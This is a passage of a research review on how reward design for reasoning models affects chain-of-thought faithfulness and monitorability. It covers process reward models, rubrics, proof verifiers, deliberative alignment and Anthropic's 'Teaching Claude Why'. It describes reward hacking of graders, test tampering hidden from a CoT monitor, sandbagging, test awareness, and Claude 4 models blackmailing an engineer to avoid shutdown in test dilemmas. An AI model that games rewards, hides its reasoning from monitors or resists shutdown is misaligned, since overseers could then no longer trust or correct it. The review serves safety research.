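Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could learn such tasks without reasoning, so they trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with low CIR and low SR, the direct model did about as well, and was on average five percentage points more accurate. Where either score was high, the reasoning model was 18 points ahead. This fits the gradient argument that an answer reward can improve the CoT only to the extent that the CoT affects the answers.

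CIR and SR rose reliably only when accuracy rose by more than 50 points. In a separate run on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose by nearly that much, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So RLVR can strengthen the link between steps and answer when a task requires it.

An example from that run also shows why the link is not enough. The question asks for the area between y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's longer, more detailed CoT, which describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The first two corners lie outside the region. The model then takes half of a base of 6 times a height of 1.5 and gets 4.5, which would earn full marks against an answer key.

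They tested two remedies. For eight of the tasks with CIR and SR near zero, they fine-tuned the model on a few CoTs from a stronger model, o3-mini, without showing it the final answers, before applying RLVR. With no examples, SR dropped below 0.1 and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, SR reached about 0.65 and CIR about 0.4, and with 512 examples, SR reached about 0.75. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy ended at roughly 50% to 63%. A small number of demonstrations thus gave RLVR useful reasoning to reinforce, which had not emerged from RLVR alone.

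The other remedy added CIR or SR to the answer reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy was similar to that of plain RLVR. An SR reward could lead a model to repeat the question in its CoT, so they also scored the text with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains remained. But some of the samples are poor. On a puzzle about the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, the model rewarded for CIR wrote two lists of unexplained numbers, including 992 and 210, and concluded that the answer was 557. If an answer depends on text like this, the dependence is of little use to a reader.

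Other studies conflict on whether rewarding correct answers makes reasoning more or less faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning and checks whether the model's later steps and answer respond coherently, found that adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness in both model families tested. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that the written steps were necessary to the answer in 91% of mathematics cases for R1-32B, a reasoning-trained DeepSeek model, and in only 4% for the general-purpose DeepSeek V3.2. This comparison is weaker evidence than training one model in two ways, because the two models differ in much more than reinforcement learning and the pattern did not hold for Grok or Gemini.

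The fine-tuning data may explain part of the disagreement. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) trained models to play chess. Models first fine-tuned on whole sequences of moves mostly kept their reasoning faithful through reinforcement learning. When models were fine-tuned only on the best next move, their reasoning became unfaithful, and they often chose moves unconnected to what they had written. Both groups played better after the training.

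### What happens to monitorability

Rewarding correct answers doesn't directly reward a model for informing a monitor, yet monitorability often rises early in RLVR. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) examined when this happens. The researchers used Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs. Both had already learned to write long CoTs. Copies were trained for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following tasks or mixtures of these, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Another model then read the CoTs, mostly on questions with planted hints, and the researchers scored its judgments with g-mean², the product of its rates of correct flags and correct clearances.

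The table gives the average change for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge tests. The early figure is the largest gain over the starting model by step 300, and the late figure is the subsequent change from that peak.

| Training data | Early change (steps 0–300) | Late change (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
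| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best of several noisy checkpoints exaggerates the early gains somewhat. The differences between datasets are more informative, and some are large. Training Qwen3-4B on science data even lowered monitorability on code questions and on tests for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

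Instruction-following tasks require the model to satisfy constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training on these tasks also helped when it came last. Training for 600 steps on the other domains and then 600 on these tasks gave the highest peak scores in the study, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. This schedule involved more total training than the others, but late training on other data had helped little, so the extra steps alone probably don't explain the result.

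The correlation between task performance and monitorability changed sign between domains and between the two models, so better models were not reliably easier to monitor. Skill at following instructions did not predict monitorability either, but training on instruction-following tasks made models easier to monitor. Training the smaller model on these tasks alone noticeably reduced its performance on other tasks.

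Xiong and colleagues link the gains to two changes inside the models. One is sharpening, in which training makes a model's responses less varied and so lowers their entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the next token is). Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that RLVR compresses a model's solutions into a few recurring patterns. This narrowing may therefore make a model's usual solutions easier for a monitor to interpret, even as the model loses some of its rare ones.

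The other change is in attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In more monitorable checkpoints, the CoT and the answer both attended more to the prompt, and the answer often attended less to the CoT. This suggests that monitorability rose without the answer becoming more dependent on the written steps, which is consistent with the mixed results on CIR.

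The test itself may produce this pattern. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention them more often and score well, even if its reasoning doesn't determine its answer. Xiong and colleagues therefore ran another test, changing the conclusion at the end of a CoT and checking whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints that did well on this test also tended to have high g-mean². For the smaller model, the agreement was good in mathematics but inconsistent elsewhere. Attention weights are also only a rough guide to what causes an answer, so the evidence against stronger reliance on the CoT is suggestive at best.

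Training on harder problems led to lower monitorability. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 after medium ones and 0.21 after hard ones. Xiong and colleagues think the hard problems gave too few successes to sharpen the model's responses. But before training, the model had solved each of those problems between one and eight times in sixteen attempts, so there should have been a fair number of successes to reinforce, and the explanation needs more support.

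### Small models and frontier models

In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues studied much larger training runs and found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the scale of the most advanced models in late 2025. They also found that longer CoTs were generally more monitorable. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get the same capability with a more monitorable CoT. The smaller model would use more computation in total, which they call a monitorability tax.

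Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training, whereas Guan and colleagues varied how long a trained model reasons, so their results on length may be compatible despite pointing in opposite directions. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although performance improved slightly. A generous limit during training may encourage rambling, while a trained model may still reveal more when it works on a given problem for longer. If so, developers would have reason to control the two lengths separately.

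The results on continued training may differ because of the training data. Monitorability declined after step 300 in the small models trained only on mathematics, but it kept rising in those trained on all domains. Companies train their frontier models on many kinds of tasks, which is closer to training on all domains. If the data explains the difference, a frontier model could still become harder to monitor during a long final stage of training on mathematics alone.

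Size could also change how much a model needs its CoT. Even a model with three billion weights could learn many of the ReasoningGym tasks without reasoning, and a frontier model can do far more without writing anything down. That would make low CIR more common on routine tasks, while the hardest tasks would still require written steps. However, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of post-training, which suggests the opposite effect. Results from small models are therefore a poor basis for predicting even the direction of the effect in frontier models.

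Frontier runs are also limited as evidence because they are less controlled than experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model. They combine rewards for matching an answer key with other kinds of reward, and OpenAI later discovered that graders in some of its runs had seen the CoT. If monitorability stays stable in such a run, that is reassuring about the whole mixture, but it doesn't show the effect of rewarding correct answers alone.

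## Rewards for correct steps and complete arguments

Because an answer key can reward flawed reasoning, developers sometimes reward the steps themselves. Suppose a model solves the pen problem (twelve pens at three for £2) in three steps:

1. Twelve pens make six groups of three.
2. Each group costs £2.
3. Six times two is eight.

The mistakes in steps 1 and 3 cancel out, so the answer of £8 matches the answer key and gets a reward of 1. A process reward would catch these mistakes. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), a language model that estimates how likely each step is to be correct. A PRM might score these steps 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The product of these scores is about 0.002, compared with about 0.88 for a sound solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.98 and 0.95.

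Developers use such scores to rank solutions or to train the model. In ranking, the model writes many solutions and developers keep the one the PRM scores highest, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In training, the scores become part of the reward, often at the end of each step, so good early steps can earn credit even if a later step is wrong.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from solutions with a label on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), human annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. The team collected 9,856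 labels this way.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) had scored highly despite a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

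*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A second model, the completer, continues the solution from a given step N times, with N = 8 in the experiments. The step then gets one of two labels:

soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a binary search to reduce the computation needed to find the first error in a solution. If no continuation from the middle step reaches the correct answer, the first error is probably in the first half, so the search continues there.

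Sampling measures whether the completer can still reach the correct answer after a step, not whether the step itself is correct. After "Twelve pens make six groups of three", a good completer might notice the mistake and reach £8 in three of eight attempts. The soft label would be 0.375, but the hard label would be 1, so a PRM trained on hard labels would learn that the false step was correct.

### The early experiments

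Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on grade-school mathematics and compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning. The feedback on reasoning included fine-tuning on solutions written by people. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered problems where the reasoning contained a mistake.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
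|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a grader trained on final answers | The same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |

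The first two rows support the usual summary of this paper, that feedback on reasoning gives similar accuracy with far fewer reasoning errors. The last row complicates that summary, because a grader trained without step labels did as well as the PRM. Its scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it, though Uesato and colleagues thought this might be specific to this dataset. Both of the best systems also began with human solutions, so the demonstrations explain some of their performance. The error rates are also rough. The 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one or both raters had to object to a step.

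Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems, and found a clearer advantage for the PRM in ranking solutions. From 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The researchers didn't use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result shows that a PRM can recognise good solutions but not that training with one improves a model's reasoning.

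*Math-Shepherd* used its process reward model to train Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. The share of competition problems Mistral-7B solved rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the grader had learned from final answers. These figures measure how often the model's answers were right and don't show whether its reasoning was sound.

RLVR has since become the main method for problems with answer keys, because it needs no grading model that the trained model could exploit. Research on graders has moved towards cheaper labels, written critiques and tasks without answer keys.

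### How label errors spread

A PRM trained on cheap labels learns their mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on labels from three sources and tested the models on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones.

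| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers when ranking eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best error detection from the least data, but the worst ranking results. The differences in ranking were small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%. A plausible reason for the reversal is that ranking tests count only final answers, so they favour a PRM that tolerates mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. Among such solutions, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 3.8% of cases, against 38.2% for one trained on human labels. Several popular PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mainly grading the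 answer.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which sampling and the larger model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. Their final PRM, with seven billion weights, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and caught 53.9% of the lucky mistakes. Filtering the data this way required eight continuations per step and a check by a model with 72 billion weights.

Sampling works even less well with reasoning models because they are good at repairing mistakes. When *Athena* (2025) used one as the completer, more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such repairs and correct the labels, then has the PRM refine the remaining labels as it trains. This raised F1 by up to 27 points.

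### Graders that write critiques

An ordinary PRM produces only a number for each step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one that writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. They had a reasoning model write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, and fine-tuned several models on these critiques. The probability that a fine-tuned model assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the step's score.

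Graders fine-tuned on the 1,000 critiques, which covered only about 8,000 step labels, beat conventional PRMs trained on about 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. Fine-tuning the largest took 4.5 hours on a single GPU. The graders take more compute to run, however, because they write roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while a conventional PRM can score a whole solution in one pass. Without the fine-tuning, reasoning models graded inconsistently. Some got stuck in loops or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by 3 to 4 points. Khalifa and colleagues used their graders for ranking and search, so their results show how well the graders find errors, but not whether training with them prevents errors.

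A critic can also learn to hack its reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critic rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write far too many criticisms. After the researchers switched to a score that also penalised irrelevant points, the critic began repeating the same points late in training.

### Verifiers for whole proofs

In a proof problem, the argument is the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score experts gave the proof.

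This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and justify it with faults that didn't exist. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in a critique are real and justify the score. The reward became

verifier reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × critique quality

Format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise, and the meta-verifier rates the quality of the critique. Average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier provided both the reward and the measurement, so some of the gain may come from critiques that it rated higher but that were no better.

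The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work:

writer reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is again accuracy times critique quality. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the writer receives 0.24 for admitting the fatal flaw and describing it correctly, and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the writer benefits from being honest about a failure but benefits much more from fixing the proof.

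Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence that the whole system can produce rigorous arguments, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward because the system also used a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 critiques of each and up to 16 rounds of 512 revised proofs. Training needed fewer experts over time, and automatic labels replaced them entirely in the last two rounds of training.

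The verifier grades only the proof that the model submits, not any scratch work before it, so this is an output reward in the terms of the earlier equations. The proof must be sound to earn the reward, but the CoT that led to it could still be messy or misleading.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also rewards its verifier for the quality of its analysis, and accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check had an independent 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw, at least one of the eight would catch it 94% of the time. But if each also had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proof, together they would reject about a third of good proofs. In practice, this strict rule worked well, and the system clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging proofs.

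### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

Medical advice has no answer key and can't be proved. For such tasks, a developer can write a checklist, or rubric, for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the reward as

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. An essential item has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one essential item, one important item and one pitfall, a response that misses only the important item earns 1.9/2.6, or about 0.73.

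A strong model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 rubric items per question, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded 16 responses to each question. The best results came when the grader read the rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the items. On a set of medical conversations, training with rubrics led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for training with the grader's unaided ratings and 31.7% when the grader compared responses with a reference answer. Training with rubrics written without reference answers led to 32.0%, almost the same as comparing responses with a reference answer directly, so much of the benefit depends on having good reference answers.

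Those scores measure the quality of responses, but rubrics can also target reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses them to discourage sudden jumps to a right answer that the preceding steps don't justify. The paper links these jumps to recalled answers, but its evidence for the link is only correlational. Its rubrics needed a strong model and manual filtering, so some of the benefit may come from that model's knowledge.

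### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every inference is valid. *PhysProver* (2026), a system for proving theorems in physics, gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. It also gives 0 to any proof containing "sorry" or "admit", placeholders that would let a model leave steps unproved. Training a model with seven billion weights this way took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

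With a formal proof, checking the final output also checks every step, so two mistakes can't cancel out as they did in the pen example. But any English reasoning before the proof can still contain errors, and if the theorem was translated badly, a valid proof will prove the wrong thing. Someone also has to state the problems formally, which is rarely possible in medicine or law.

Some researchers are trying to extend formal checks to other kinds of reasoning. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise verifiers for proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check that each step's input and output are of the types its operation allows. The check needs no step labels or learned grader. It would catch a step that produces a date where the next step needs a price, but a wrong price might still pass.

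### How models learn to please the grader

A PRM that ranks solutions well can still be a bad source of reward, because training pushes the model toward whatever the PRM overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on hard competition problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because the Qwen PRM checks for wrong steps and this sentence contains none.

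To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. When they reworded ordinary solutions, however, a larger Skywork PRM's scores hardly changed. A grader can therefore pass a test for stylistic bias and still have a bias that a model will learn to exploit during training. The experiment was deliberately harsh, with a small model, problems it could rarely solve and no reward for right answers, so it shows what can happen when a model is trained with a PRM more than what a typical training run would produce.

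Models can also exploit the way a developer combines step scores. If the reward is the average, a solution with two doubtful steps at 0.5 improves from 0.5 to 0.9 when the model adds eight trivial steps at 1.0. If the reward is the product, every extra step scored below 1.0 lowers it, and twenty good steps at 0.98 score only 0.67. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models kept adding steps under some rewards and put the whole solution into a single step under another. When the reward didn't restrict the format, they also appended unrelated problems that they had already solved.

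Rubrics have similar weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, with a stronger one. At each checkpoint, three frontier models judged the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical grading mistakes included giving credit when a response met only half of a two-part item or only implied a required claim.

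A better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the frontier models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and little penalised errors or padding. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the pattern also appeared in their science runs.

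One common defence is to use the answer check to limit the process reward. *R2-Write* (2026) gives its process reward only if the answer has also earned some reward, so a model gains nothing from elegant reasoning when its answer earns none. *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, uses rubrics as a pass-or-fail test on the final answer, so meeting more items earns nothing extra. These rules would have prevented the exploit in which an empty sentence satisfied the Qwen PRM, but they can't stop a model from adding steps that merely look good when its answer is right.

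### Grading for correctness and grading for good intentions

A process reward that grades steps in the CoT is a CoT reward, as is a penalty for stating a plan to cheat, but the two interact differently with the output reward. On a hard problem, where the right answer depends on correct steps, the output reward pushes the model to compute each step correctly, and the process reward pushes it to write the step correctly. The model can satisfy both by doing the work properly.

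In an impossible programming task of the kind described earlier, tampering with the tests might earn an output reward of 1, while a monitor subtracts 0.5 if the CoT mentions tampering. An honest failure then earns 0, tampering that the CoT mentions earns 0.5, and tampering that it doesn't mention earns 1. The output reward pushes the model's computation towards tampering while the penalty pushes its CoT away from mentioning it, so the model gets the highest reward when it tampers and its CoT hides this.

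Grading for correctness loses this advantage when the model already knows the answer, because it can then earn the output reward whatever steps it writes. The model can write a textbook derivation just to satisfy the grader, and a monitor would learn less from it about how the model got its answer than from an answer openly presented as a guess.

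## Training on written principles

A constitution is a written statement of principles, such as honesty or respect for privacy, that a developer wants a model to follow in every conversation. It is more general than a rubric, so training on one can cover questions that have no answer key, including whether a model should cheat when it gets the chance.

Written principles can change a model's weights only through a reward or through text that the model learns to predict. Developers have had models rank or rewrite answers according to the principles, fine-tuned models on reasoning that cites the principles, and trained models on documents and stories about them. Of these methods, only fine-tuning on reasoning puts chains of thought into the training data.

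### Ranking and rewriting answers

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced training on written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a model to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles for rewriting answers and 16 for ranking them.

In the rewriting stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the example, the model criticises its answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and its new answer advises against the hacking. After four rounds for each request, the researchers fine-tune a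 pretrained model on the rewritten answers, leaving out the critiques.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if the rewrite hardly depends on the critique, the critique reveals little about how the model arrived at the new answer.

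In the ranking stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B. A second model reads both, along with a principle, and estimates the probability p that A is better. A preference model then learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces these judgments. The usual loss for one pair is

L = −[p · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)]

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p)), so a p of 0.75 leads to a gap of about 1.1 between the scores. Reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward, and the principle thereby becomes a multiplier on every token of the answer.

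Bai and colleagues also had the judging model reason step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually ended in favor of one answer, so p was close to 0 or 1. A p of 0.99 would create a gap of 4.6, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting p to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the gap at about 0.4, worked better.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and about as helpful. With too much training, however, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful requests. Training had reinforced wording that the preference model overrated, which can also happen with a process reward model.

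These 2022 models wrote no CoT before answering, so the results are about their conduct, not their reasoning. If a developer used the same reward to train a reasoning model, it would also scale the training updates to the CoT tokens.

### Reasoning that cites the rules

A model trained on rankings has to infer the rules behind them from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method for teaching a model the text of the rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1.

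The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then put the relevant part of the safety specification, s, in front of a user's request, q, and have the model write a CoT, c, and an output, o. Next they remove the specification and fine-tune the model to produce the same text without it:

(c, o) ~ π(c, o | s, q), then minimise −log π(c, o | q)

The specification is no longer in the prompt, so the model can assign a high probability to a CoT that quotes a rule only if its weights store something about that rule.

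In OpenAI's main example, a user sends a request in a letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its CoT and finds that the user wants a payment method the police can't trace. It then recalls the policy, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses.

A monitor could easily follow this CoT, but the model has been trained to write CoTs of this kind. The cited rules may still affect the answer, because the output came after the CoT in the training examples, so a model that uses the CoT will usually predict the output better. But if a request is obviously harmful, the model may be set to refuse before it cites a rule, and include the citation only because it was trained to. Researchers could test whether the cited rule affects the answer by changing the rule partway through the CoT and seeing whether the answer changes.

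After fine-tuning, the model undergoes reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the specification. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, explains that the reward model scores the final response and is not given the CoT. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that only appears to follow the specification, although the reward for the answer still affects the CoT.

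The CoT is less protected during fine-tuning because the loss covers every CoT token. A reward model also filters the examples beforehand, and if its input includes the CoT, the filtering acts as a CoT reward, for the reasons given earlier about selecting training data.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that the whole system worked, but o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training. The results also measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the CoTs became more faithful.

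Other developers have used a stronger model to write the training examples for a weaker one, an approach that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines. This makes it harder to assume that the weaker model's stated reasoning is faithful, because the examples record how the stronger model handled the request. The weaker model may learn to cite the right rule before it can apply that rule.

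The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well for enforcing a content policy but objects to using it as the main way to align more capable models. He thinks it helps a model that already has the right aims avoid mistakes within a fixed set of rules. If the aims or the rules are wrong, he argues, reasoning more carefully about the rules doesn't fix them, and using a model to judge outputs during training can entrench the original mistake. He also notes that OpenAI's tests used attacks designed for models that did not reason about the rules, so new attacks might work better.

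A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. This caveat applies to the 2025 stress test of deliberative alignment by Schoen and colleagues, which looked for covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. A model that has learned to think about rules may also get better at noticing when someone is checking whether it follows them. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight beyond the scenario in front of the model "metagaming", and warns that models may stop putting such reasoning into words in the CoT. Covert actions could therefore fall partly because of test awareness, even if the CoT doesn't mention a test.

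### Explaining good behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the copies misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

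They first generated scenarios that resembled the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. Training on these had little effect. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons in the second.

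| Training data | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Test-like cases showing good behaviour, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like cases that also gave ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Test-like cases that also gave ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
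| The same advice without the step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite against the constitution | 19% |

The published transcripts show the difference. In one transcript from the plain set, an assistant that assesses damaged boats considers at length how a rival system threatens safety, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence. In a transcript written with the added instruction, the assistant explains that changing performance data would falsify records, criticises how its performance is measured and plans to raise the matter through proper channels.

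Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of admirable reasoning work better than examples of good actions alone. The effect was large and held when they gave each dataset exactly 8,000 transcripts. But besides changing the explanations, the added instruction made the assistant more open and more willing to defer to people, which could have reduced misbehaviour even without better explanations. To isolate the effect of the explanations, a developer would have to delete only them and keep the actions and attitudes the same.

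The advice dataset is the stronger evidence that a lesson can carry over to new situations. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the assistant faces no threat and has nothing to sabotage. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut down without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests faster responses for actions that are easy to reverse. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice still matched training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

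The advice also improved behaviour more on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that alignment learned from test-like cases "might not generalize well out-of-distribution", meaning to situations unlike those in training. A model trained on such cases can therefore pass the test without becoming much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

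The final rewrite mattered most. A model drafted the advice with part of the constitution in its instructions, then a fresh copy of the model compared the draft with the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the untreated model's 22%. The step is based on the rewriting in *Constitutional AI*. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote its own training data this way, so a model that is shown the principles can write better advice than it follows by default, and training can turn some of that advice into behaviour.

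### What the explanations leave open

Extended thinking was off in all the demonstration and advice datasets, so the training data contained no hidden CoTs. "Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation the assistant gives in its visible answer. Any effect on hidden CoTs would have to come through the shared weights.

The experiments therefore show that explanations in the training data can improve what a model does, but they don't show whether its CoT becomes more faithful or more informative to a monitor. A model that has learned to explain good decisions well might reason the same way in its CoT. It might also learn to use ethical language when explaining any decision, including a bad one. That habit would make monitoring harder, even if bad decisions became less common.

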